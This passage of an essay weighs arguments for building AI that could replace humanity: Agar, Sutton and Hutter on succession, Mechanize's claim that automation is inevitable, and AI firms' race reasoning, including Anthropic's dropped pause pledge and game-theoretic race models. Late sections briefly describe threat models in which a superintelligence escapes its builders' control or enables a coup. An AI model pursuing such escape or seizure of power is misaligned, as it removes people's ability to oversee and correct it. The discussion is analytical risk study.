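The philosopher Nicholas Agar would have a reason to object even if the successors were conscious, happy and kind. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, he opposed enhancing people far beyond present human limits. He defended what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that would have no value for members of another. People who train for months to finish a marathon may rightly treasure it, although a being that could cover the distance in a minute would see no value in doing so. Agar was thinking mainly of enhanced humans, but his reasoning also applies to machines, because a world of excellent machine lives might contain nothing that we have reason to love.

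Shiller regards this sort of attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. He understands why creatures attached to their existence would hesitate, but he thinks a fair judge would try to set the attachment aside. The comparison is not quite right, because racists wrong existing people by denying them things they need and are owed. Deciding not to build our own replacements deprives no one, since the machines do not exist. A father can also love his daughter best without thinking she is better than the neighbours' children, and he has no duty to the world to swap her for a happier child.

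Agar's view concerns agent-relative value, so he can accept Shiller's claim that the world would be better, judged impartially, with the machines in it, while denying that this settles what we should do. His view gives us a reason only to keep our way of life going. If conscious machines did exist, our fondness for human customs would not entitle us to mistreat them, and we would still have to answer Sutton's complaint about servitude.

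Sutton came close to Agar on one point when he told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate them or to see them as strangers and be horrified. He hopes people will choose to celebrate. But if the choice is ours, those who choose otherwise are not mistaken, and their preference should count when people decide whether to build successors.

### Cheap lives

Hutter leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be desirable. He wonders whether any value is universal, and suggests one candidate, the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it. He is more definite about how an explosion would change the value of a single life. Once minds are software, anyone could copy them for little more than the cost of memory and computing power. He thinks we value human life partly because it is expensive and laborious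 to replace, so the motive to value minds will decline if they become cheap. Governments would stop paying his salary when a digital copy of him could do the same research almost for free. People with a backup from yesterday would take risks that would now be reckless. People might come to accept freezing, altering or deleting minds at will, as they do with software today.

This confuses how easily a life can be replaced with how much it is worth to the one who lives it. Bread is cheaper than it used to be, but a loaf still feeds a hungry person just as well. If somebody deletes a mind and restores it from yesterday's backup, it may lose only a day, but a mind without a backup loses everything, however many other minds exist. A larger population alone doesn't necessarily make people careless about individual lives, either. The world's population has grown about fivefold since 1900, and many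 countries have abolished the death penalty in that time.

Hutter's warning is still plausible as a prediction about behaviour, because people often treat things badly when they are easy to replace. He expects the change to come well before any singularity, as soon as people can run minds in a virtual world, and he doubts that anyone would pass laws against experimenting on them. Bostrom assumed that the lives in his calculation would be worth living, and called this a weak assumption because a civilisation able to settle the galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to provide them. If owners ran vast numbers of disposable minds in misery, each second of earlier settlement might add 10²⁹ lives that it would have been better not to create.

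## Mechanize's argument that automation will come anyway

Richard Sutton called succession to AI inevitable and urged people to embrace it. The founders of Mechanize, a company that works towards "the full automation of the economy", likewise argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that nobody can prevent the automation of all human jobs and that people should speed it up. Full automation would include AI research, so it could lead to an intelligence explosion.

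### The stream and the valley

The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, by banning some technologies and promoting others, but it will still reach the valley floor. The authors expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever people choose now. Their argument is:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, in an order that nobody designed. Once the earlier ones exist, the next follows quickly.
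2. People can hold a technology back if it has good substitutes, or if its advantages take generations to appear. They cannot permanently give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
3. Machines that replace workers will offer such an advantage, because they don't use up anyone's time.
4. So full automation will come.
5. It will probably do far more good than harm, so people should hasten it.

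Mechanize illustrates the third step with cleaning. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Mechanize accepts that AI will assist workers while its abilities are limited, but in the long run it expects machines that do the whole job to outcompete those that only assist.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago suggests that the company insists on inevitability because it needs recruits. He may be right about the motive, but the claim could still be true, so the argument for it still has to be examined. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he recommends building more AI that serves individual users and co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops it.

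### What simultaneous invention shows

The essay's first evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

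The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the right conditions exist, and do not depend on any one inventor. The second claim is hard to dispute for the inventions on their list, since we would still have telephones if Bell had been ill in 1876.

However, some of the conditions depend on people's decisions. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the electric railroad was not inevitable, "given the railroad and electric motors". People had already chosen to build both. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote in their support, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators are concentrating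 on the problem. If investigators jointly refused to work on the problem, they would remove that last condition, as biologists did for seven months when they paused work on recombinant DNA.

A list of things that people invented twice also can't show whether people can refuse to invent something, because it leaves out whatever nobody invented. Even if an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor, people may still be able to decide against it.

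Such a list also doesn't show how common simultaneous invention is. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of innovation research from New Things Under the Sun, collects estimates from fuller samples. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be beaten this way. A near-complete record of protein structures gives a similar figure, 2.9%. Formal disputes over who invented something first arose for only about 0.02% of US patents.

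If there is a 2.5% chance each year that someone else will publish a given idea, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. At that rate, most ideas would go unpublished for at least twenty years without their original author. But important ideas attract more people. The protein group that most interested researchers drew almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical one. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12%.

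New Things Under the Sun concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust, but the details are not. This supports part of the Mechanize essay. A machine able to do every job would obviously be worth a great deal, so many companies will try to build one whether or not Mechanize does.

The claim that everything would happen in roughly the same order and the same way is less well supported. When the First World War cut German scientists off from their colleagues in the Allied countries, the two sides' research topics drifted further apart every year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

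As for timing, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But inventions don't always follow so quickly. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. OpenAI was quick because it had already decided to spend heavily on larger models. Drago adds that Google chose to publish the design behind these models, and that donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work. He thinks decisions like these brought human-level AI decades closer. That estimate can't be tested, but if he is even partly right, the date depended on people's choices.

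### Five thousand years without carts

The second piece of evidence is that societies that had no contact with each other developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

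They also name the wheel as something that civilisations invented independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though the Maya had a paved road more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago is not convinced, because people can push wheelbarrows and because the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with cargo.

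People in Europe and the Middle East were using wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BC, so Mexico was some 5,000 years behind when the Spanish arrived. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mexico got carts eventually. But a case in which a technology came 5,000 years late cannot show that it is impossible to delay automation by fifty years, which would be the rest of most adults' lives.

The example also shows why delay is harder now. The Aztecs could manage without carts, guns or steel until people who had them crossed the ocean. No large country is that isolated today, and one that gave up automation would soon face others that had kept it.

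### Bans that came late

The essay gives three examples of failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing presses in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and failed within five years, because the software spread over the internet.

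In each of these cases, a government was trying to stop people from using or copying technology that already existed, which is harder than preventing a first invention. People can copy and share both encryption software and trained AI systems as files, so the examples are a good warning against acting late. They are much less useful for judging whether the few companies able to train the first such AI system could agree not to.

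Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear weapons are the true test, because nothing else can do what they do. But most of the governments Maas counted as starting or considering a programme gave it up. There was also no worldwide attempt to prevent the first bomb. The United States proposed international control in 1946, the year after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Human cloning is the hardest case for the authors. They answer that its competitive advantages would take many decades to appear, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. Their answer is reasonable, but Drago objects that it makes the view impossible to refute, since they can call any technology that people give up unimportant. They could meet this objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance.

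Even then, they would have hardly any cases to test, because the technology would have to offer a quick and overwhelming advantage, have no substitute, and face a serious worldwide effort to stop it before anyone had built it. It is hard to think of one example. Barnett and colleagues write that giving up such a technology seems to be beyond our capabilities, but people have scarcely tried. For the same reason, nobody can cite a past success as proof that trying would work.

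### When competition makes determinism true

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published an account of technological determinism that better explains this mixed record. He argued that determinists and their critics can each be right under different conditions, and that the most important condition is how strongly societies compete, militarily and economically.

Where competition is fierce, a society that rejects a useful technology loses wars or markets to those that adopt it. It has to copy them or be absorbed, so the societies that survive come to resemble each other. Law and custom have more influence where competition is weak, and a society can keep a less efficient practice because its people like it. Japan's restriction of firearms fits this pattern, since it did not outlast the country's isolation.

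Barnett and colleagues rely on the same mechanism when they say that a nation without AI will quickly fall far behind. Suppose two countries have equal economies. One automates and grows by 20% a year, while the other refuses and grows by 2%. After ten years the first economy is about five times the size of the second, and few governments would accept that. A one-year delay would leave the second country about 15% poorer than its rival, a heavy but survivable loss. If both countries waited, neither would fall behind.

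On Dafoe's account, determinism is true only while the competition lasts, and people can change how they compete. France and Germany, for example, fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency. Kulveit makes this point against Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity does not act as a well-coordinated agent today, but thinks it is becoming more capable of acting deliberately, and a civilisation that could do so could choose among technologies. Coordination may well develop too slowly to affect AI, but the Mechanize essay treats today's level of coordination as permanent.

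Competition also favors whatever helps a group win, even if it doesn't help the group's members live well. The skeletons of many early farmers suggest that they were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. But farmland could feed more people, and farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across most of the world. If automation spreads for a similar reason, its spread is not evidence that it will make people better off.

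### Steering the order

Drago's title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved and who will be damned. He uses "technocalvinism" for the belief that technology's course is equally settled, so nobody is to blame for pushing it along. He agrees that the internet could not have come before the industrial revolution. But he thinks people can choose which of the possible next technologies to build first. For example, they can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows. Choosing the order in this way is usually called differential technological development.

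His best example is renewable energy. Solar power once cost far more than coal, so ordinary buyers had little reason to want it. Governments and investors paid for it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and solar can now compete on price.

Drago wants to do the same with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He expects people to pay for tools that keep them employable, and thinks the makers will improve the tools as sales grow. He argues that this has to start soon, because people who have lost their wages can't buy much.

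The comparison has a weakness, because electricity from a solar panel is as useful as electricity from coal, but a business that uses a tool instead of an independent machine must also pay an operator. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, and a free tool lets her do ten hours' work in one. The labour for what used to be an hour's work now costs $2. A machine that does the same work alone for $1 will still undercut her. Drago concedes that assisted workers may not stay competitive at every task, and says he can't guarantee that his plan will succeed.

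So he hasn't shown that people can avoid full automation forever, but he doesn't need to in order to refute the claim that the order is fixed. The order can matter a great deal even if full automation comes eventually. If researchers learn how to control very capable machines before anyone builds them, the result may be quite different from what happens if they learn afterwards. As Drago observes, Mechanize is trying to change the order by bringing automation forward before tools that assist people have caught up.

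### Single decisions and long averages

Ilija Lichkovski, who answered Mechanize in an essay on LessWrong, objects that history often depends on what a few people do at a few moments. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, a nuclear war might have followed. Lichkovski thinks that turning points like this accumulate, so possible histories increasingly diverge.

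In the history of many technologies, one laboratory's bad luck has probably been offset by another's good luck. Similarly, nobody can predict one coin toss, but 10,000 tosses will almost always come up heads between 48% and 52% of the time. A nuclear war or the launch of a machine that nobody could control would be different, because no later events could offset it. Lichkovski's argument is therefore more convincing about the last few decisions before an intelligence explosion than about the general development of AI.

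He also uses the example of movable type, which printers in China had centuries before Johannes Gutenberg. It changed much less there, partly because they needed thousands of characters. A colleague who writes as senyakk answers in *Human agency at stake* that this was only a delay, since printing spread in the end and computers now handle Chinese script easily. Senyakk argues that people have to produce things to live and over time replace each method with a better one, so nothing short of a worldwide catastrophe will prevent automation.

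On this view, people can still decide where and how fast to use the machines, and who gains from them. Most people lack a say because a few others own the technology, so senyakk wants humanity to take full ownership and control of what it produces. Ownership matters, since the same robots could shorten everyone's working week or make most people destitute. But a public that could take the whole of industry away from its owners could also decide not to build one of its products, or to wait thirty years.

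### A determinist who is worried

The Substack essay *Water Above the Ocean* accepts much of Mechanize's determinism. It says that the way a society produces things explains a good deal about how its people live, and gives the example that farming with ploughs, which rewards physical strength, led to more patriarchal societies than farming with hoes.

The author points out that not all water has reached the sea. Some sits in lakes high above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish have kept their way of life despite modern incentives to give it up. Their example is comforting for anyone who wants to abstain, but they live inside a rich country that defends them, and a country with hostile neighbours could not count on such protection.

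The end of the British Empire is a better example. The author thinks it was bound to happen, because Britain was too small to run such distant territories forever. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. An official in Delhi in 1946 who reasoned that the details didn't matter because independence was coming anyway would have made a terrible mistake.

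This writer fears automation because of determinism, and shares the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. The writer also cares about the harm delay can do, and supports getting self-driving cars onto the roads quickly because they could save lives. But speeding everything up leaves less time to prepare, and the writer thinks Mechanize should have argued that this trade-off is worthwhile.

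The essay's case for automation is short. It promises cures that would greatly lengthen people's lives, and suggests we might also end chronic pain and become capable of more joy. It does not discuss who would receive these benefits. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred.

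People without wages could avoid poverty by living on investments or public support, and Mechanize has argued elsewhere that rich countries already redistribute income on a vast scale and would continue to do so. But their governments now depend on workers who can strike. Barnett had written that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Whether full automation is desirable depends largely on preventing that, and automating quickly would give governments less time to do it.

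### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers discussed the "lazy argument" that fate makes effort pointless. In the version Cicero reports in *On Fate*, you are fated either to recover from an illness or not to recover, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor. So there is no point in calling one.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this argument, replying that some events are fated together. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, and it would be absurd to say that he will have the son whether or not he does. In the same way, if you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, then your call to the doctor is fated too, and your recovery depends on it even if it is certain.

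Full automation would likewise happen because people design chips, train models and lend money. Even if it were certain, that would only be because people were going to do these things. The comparison with a stream is misleading because water runs downhill without anyone's help.

Chrysippus's answer does protect Mechanize from one of Drago's objections. Drago says that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything for it, and he thinks Karl Marx undermined his own theory by writing a pamphlet to bring about a revolution he considered certain. But Marx could have replied that people who read pamphlets would bring about the revolution. Similarly, Mechanize can hire engineers without contradicting itself if it believes that engineers like these will bring about automation. However, a prediction that people will do something isn't a reason for them to do it, so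 Mechanize still hasn't given engineers a reason to apply.

### Why hasten it?

Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. This claim depends on which parts of the future they assume are fixed.

If nothing about automation depends on us, including when it comes and what form it takes, then building it is as pointless as resisting it. Neither an engineer who joins Mechanize nor a protester outside its office would have any effect on it.

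Mechanize seems to believe, roughly, that automation is bound to arrive but that its date or form is not fixed. It admits that barriers can delay automation, and it asks people to help speed it up. But if people can affect the date, anyone who wants to speed automation up has to explain why an earlier date is better. Its inevitability is not a reason, because a person can accept that automation is inevitable and still want it to come later.

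An argument for hastening automation has to weigh what people would gain against what they would risk. About 62 million people die each year, so if full automation prevented all deaths from the day it arrived, a very generous assumption, bringing it forward by a month would save roughly five million lives. But if losing a month of preparation raised the chance of killing all eight billion of us by more than about 0.06 percentage points, haste would be expected to kill more people than it saved. Barnett and colleagues estimate neither the benefit nor the added risk. They might have a good case, but they would need estimates of this kind to make it, and they can't get them from the history of the telephone.

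Even if automation will come anyway, Mechanize needs a separate argument for the kind of automation it pursues. An engineer who could work on robots for dangerous jobs, or on tools for doctors, would need a reason to work on replacing all workers instead.

Mechanize could reply that one company can hasten automation by adding its own effort but can't delay it, because it can't make its rivals stop. This is true but incomplete, since the company can also stay out or support rules that would bind its rivals too. Like Ord's first farmers, Mechanize could take credit only for the time it saved, which would be very little if its rivals were about to automate the economy anyway.

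## The AI companies' argument that someone worse would build it

Mechanize wants automation to come sooner, but the companies that build the most advanced AI usually give a more cautious reason for their work. They accept that the technology could be catastrophic, but they think others will develop it anyway and that everyone will be safer if careful companies are among the leaders. If they are right, even someone who dreads an intelligence explosion could have a reason to help build AI that might start one.

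### A calculated bet

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic admits that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

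OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, the company wrote that campaigning for safety would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI first.

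When a company says that AI is coming "regardless", it needs to show only that AI is inevitable whatever that company does. For a new company this is probably true. It is much less obvious that AI is inevitable whatever the leading companies do together, because only a handful of developers can train the most advanced systems. When one of them says that AI is coming anyway, it mainly means that the others will build it.

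### The pledge to pause

Anthropic used to make a stronger safety promise than it does now. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. That promise did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did.

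The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic says the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

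The company now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
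- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies to a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that worries Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. For the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

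The last reason explains why Anthropic could not promise the safeguards, but not why it should go ahead without them. A company that cannot make a system safe can decline to build it, as the old pledge required. So the case for dropping the pledge depends on the claim about rivals.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This may be sincere, but it gives very little assurance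 to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

OpenAI has a similar exception. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### West Point

Governments can reason in the same way. In a footnote, Chalmers (2010) recalls discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They discussed whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build AI first. On this reasoning, Chalmers wrote, machines more intelligent than people would be risky for the United States, but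 Chinese ones would be far riskier. He thought an arms race might begin once governments understood the stakes. Carl Shulman warned that the hope of overwhelming military advantage could lead states to pursue even very dangerous research.

The people at West Point considered whether the United States would stop alone. Their argument, like Vinge's argument from competition, does not show what would happen if both countries could agree to stop and check on each other.

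Their comparison also assumes that people could control the machine. A government that doubts this has less reason to want to be first.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer might argue that its part makes no difference because someone else would do the same work. This replaceability argument at most excuses the developer. The developer might instead argue that its part improves the outcome because someone else would do the work worse, which would be a reason to build. AI companies mostly make this stronger claim, but an engineer deciding whether to join one may rely on the replaceability argument.

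The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that most people don't take the replaceability argument very seriously in particular cases. Yet the argument is hard to answer, especially for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes on his paper, uses the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If you turn the job down and an equally good chemist takes it, the laboratory makes the same weapons.

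Glover distinguished this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal the lunch of one of a hundred villagers. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that nobody will notice one missing bean. Glover answered with the principle of divisibility, which holds that someone whose act is one of a hundred needed to cause a harm has caused a hundredth of it. An engineer who is one of a thousand therefore can't excuse herself by saying her share is small.

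She also can't be sure that her contribution would have no effect. Kagan (2011) describes a butcher who orders chickens 25 at a time. Most customers who buy a chicken don't change how many the butcher orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average. Similarly, most people who join an AI company may not change when it finishes a system. But if one in fifty completes a team and brings the date forward by fifty days, each recruit brings it forward by a day on average.

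A perfect replacement would remove even this effect, but companies usually hire the best candidate they can find, so the replacement is likely to be somewhat less good or to arrive somewhat later. A well-known researcher who refuses to work on superintelligence might also encourage a colleague to refuse. This would be an example of Glover's "spirals", which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes as cases where an act that seems to make no difference does make one through its effects on others.

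The replacement can make the same excuse. If three chemists are each willing to take the job when the other two refuse, each can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing, even though the laboratory would have no chemist if all three refused.

### Integrity and complicity

Glover was partly responding to Bernard Williams, who in 1973 described a case closer to the AI companies' situation. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal, so he would probably slow the research by accepting.

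Williams thought George could reasonably refuse. People build their lives around projects and convictions, and in Williams's view it is an attack on a person's integrity to require him to abandon these whenever someone else's behaviour makes doing so useful. Glover discussed this objection as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian writer who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him.

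This is a good defence for an engineer who won't join an AI company even if her work there would reduce the danger, but it doesn't show that another engineer is wrong to join for that reason. It also gets weaker as the stakes rise. In another of Williams's cases, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them, and Williams thought that Jim probably should. If joining would make human extinction much less likely, not wanting to take part in dangerous work would be a poor reason to refuse.

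Those who do join face an objection from complicity. In criminal law, someone who drives a robber to the bank is usually an accomplice even if another driver was available. The philosopher Christopher Kutz has argued that people are accountable for harms they intentionally take part in, even if their own part makes no difference. If an AI company's machine caused a catastrophe, its staff couldn't escape blame by pointing out that a rival's machine would have done the same. A much better defence would be that they took part to make a catastrophe less likely, but only if that was true.

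### When a careful entrant makes things safer

We can test the claim that a careful company makes things safer with some invented numbers. Suppose a rival working alone has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company could enter the race. It would have a 40% chance of winning, and if it won, the risk would be 20%. If its entry doesn't affect how the rival behaves, the total risk is

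0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%

so entering is better than staying out. But a rival with a competitor has less time for precautions. If competition raises the rival's risk above about 36.7%, the total exceeds 30% and entry makes things worse.

Staying out might also make it more likely that nobody builds the machine, for example because investors lose interest or governments find it easier to reach an agreement with fewer companies. Let *p* be the entrant's chance of winning, *a* its risk, *b* the rival's risk when alone, *b*′ the rival's risk once it has competition, and *q* the chance that nobody builds if the entrant stays out. Entry reduces the danger if

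*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*′ < (1 − *q*)*b*

(This counts the case in which nobody builds as free of risk.) If *q* is 10%, staying out carries a 27% risk, and the limit for the rival falls to about 31.7%. A few variations show how easily the answer changes:

| Assumptions | Risk if the company stays out | Entry makes things worse if the rival's risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30% | 36.7% |
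| The entrant wins only 10% of the time | 30% | 31.1% |
| The entrant's own risk is 28%, not 20% | 30% | 31.3% |
| 10% chance that nobody builds otherwise | 27% | 31.7% |
| The last two together | 27% | 26.3% |

In the last row, entry does harm even if the rival doesn't change its behaviour at all, because its risk is already 30%.

Competition would probably make the entrant less careful too. With the original numbers, entry is harmful if it raises each company's risk by more than four percentage points. If there was a 10% chance that nobody would otherwise build, an increase of one point is enough to make entry harmful.

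The founders of a company also have to estimate how careful they are, and people are bad at this. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 93% of the American drivers considered themselves more skilful than the median driver. AI founders may be better judges of themselves, but they have much more money at stake than those drivers did.

The argument also tends to create more competitors. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google to be first, and several senior researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Each group may have been right that it would be more careful than the company it worried about, but each new company also gave the others another rival to stay ahead of.

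### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how such a race affects safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

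A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. It would then score almost *s* − 0.2, whereas it would score (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. Overtaking is tempting whenever *es* is more than 0.2. The leader can therefore keep its lead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2/*e*:

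- With an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.
- With an enmity of 0.5, it can afford 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.
- With an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can afford to be completely safe.

The two teams are equally skilled in all three cases. The danger comes from how much each team dislikes the idea of the other winning. So a company that persuades the public that its rival would be a disaster may make the race more dangerous, even if it is the more careful company.

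Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This is a reason to be careful about publicising how close a race is, but it doesn't count against inspections, since a team that can verify its rival's precautions has less need to cut its own.

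The model leaves out some of what the companies rely on, because its teams can't learn from each other's safety research, lobby for a law or win customers by being careful. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safeguards, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own. That is evidence that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. But Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause because it feared that rivals would not be careful enough, which is closer to what the model predicts.

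### Why a race between states may defeat itself

The same question arises between countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should not want a race, though they don't claim that the assumptions are true.

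If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no one to race against. It could try to work in secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

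The second danger is losing control of the machine. If it could defeat every army, it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. But rapid progress also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the machine.

Even a machine that obeyed its owners could destroy what the race was meant to defend. Whoever controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, and could probably carry out a coup. A careful company that won the race would also have this power, without having been elected.

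Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might still choose to race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it chooses to build. But if an agreement with inspections could reduce the 20% to less than 10%, holding back would be safer.

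They call this a trust dilemma. As in the riskier version of Grace's game, each side wants to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with scores like these, where higher is better for you:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **You race** | 2 | 1 |

(If you read the printed table in the usual order, the 0 and the 2 are swapped, which would make holding back better whatever the other state did.) With these scores, you should hold back if you think the other state is more than about 11% likely to do so. That is encouraging, but the scores are only illustrative. If being at a rival's mercy scored −50 instead of 0, you would need to be about 86% sure that the other state would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards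 a moratorium.

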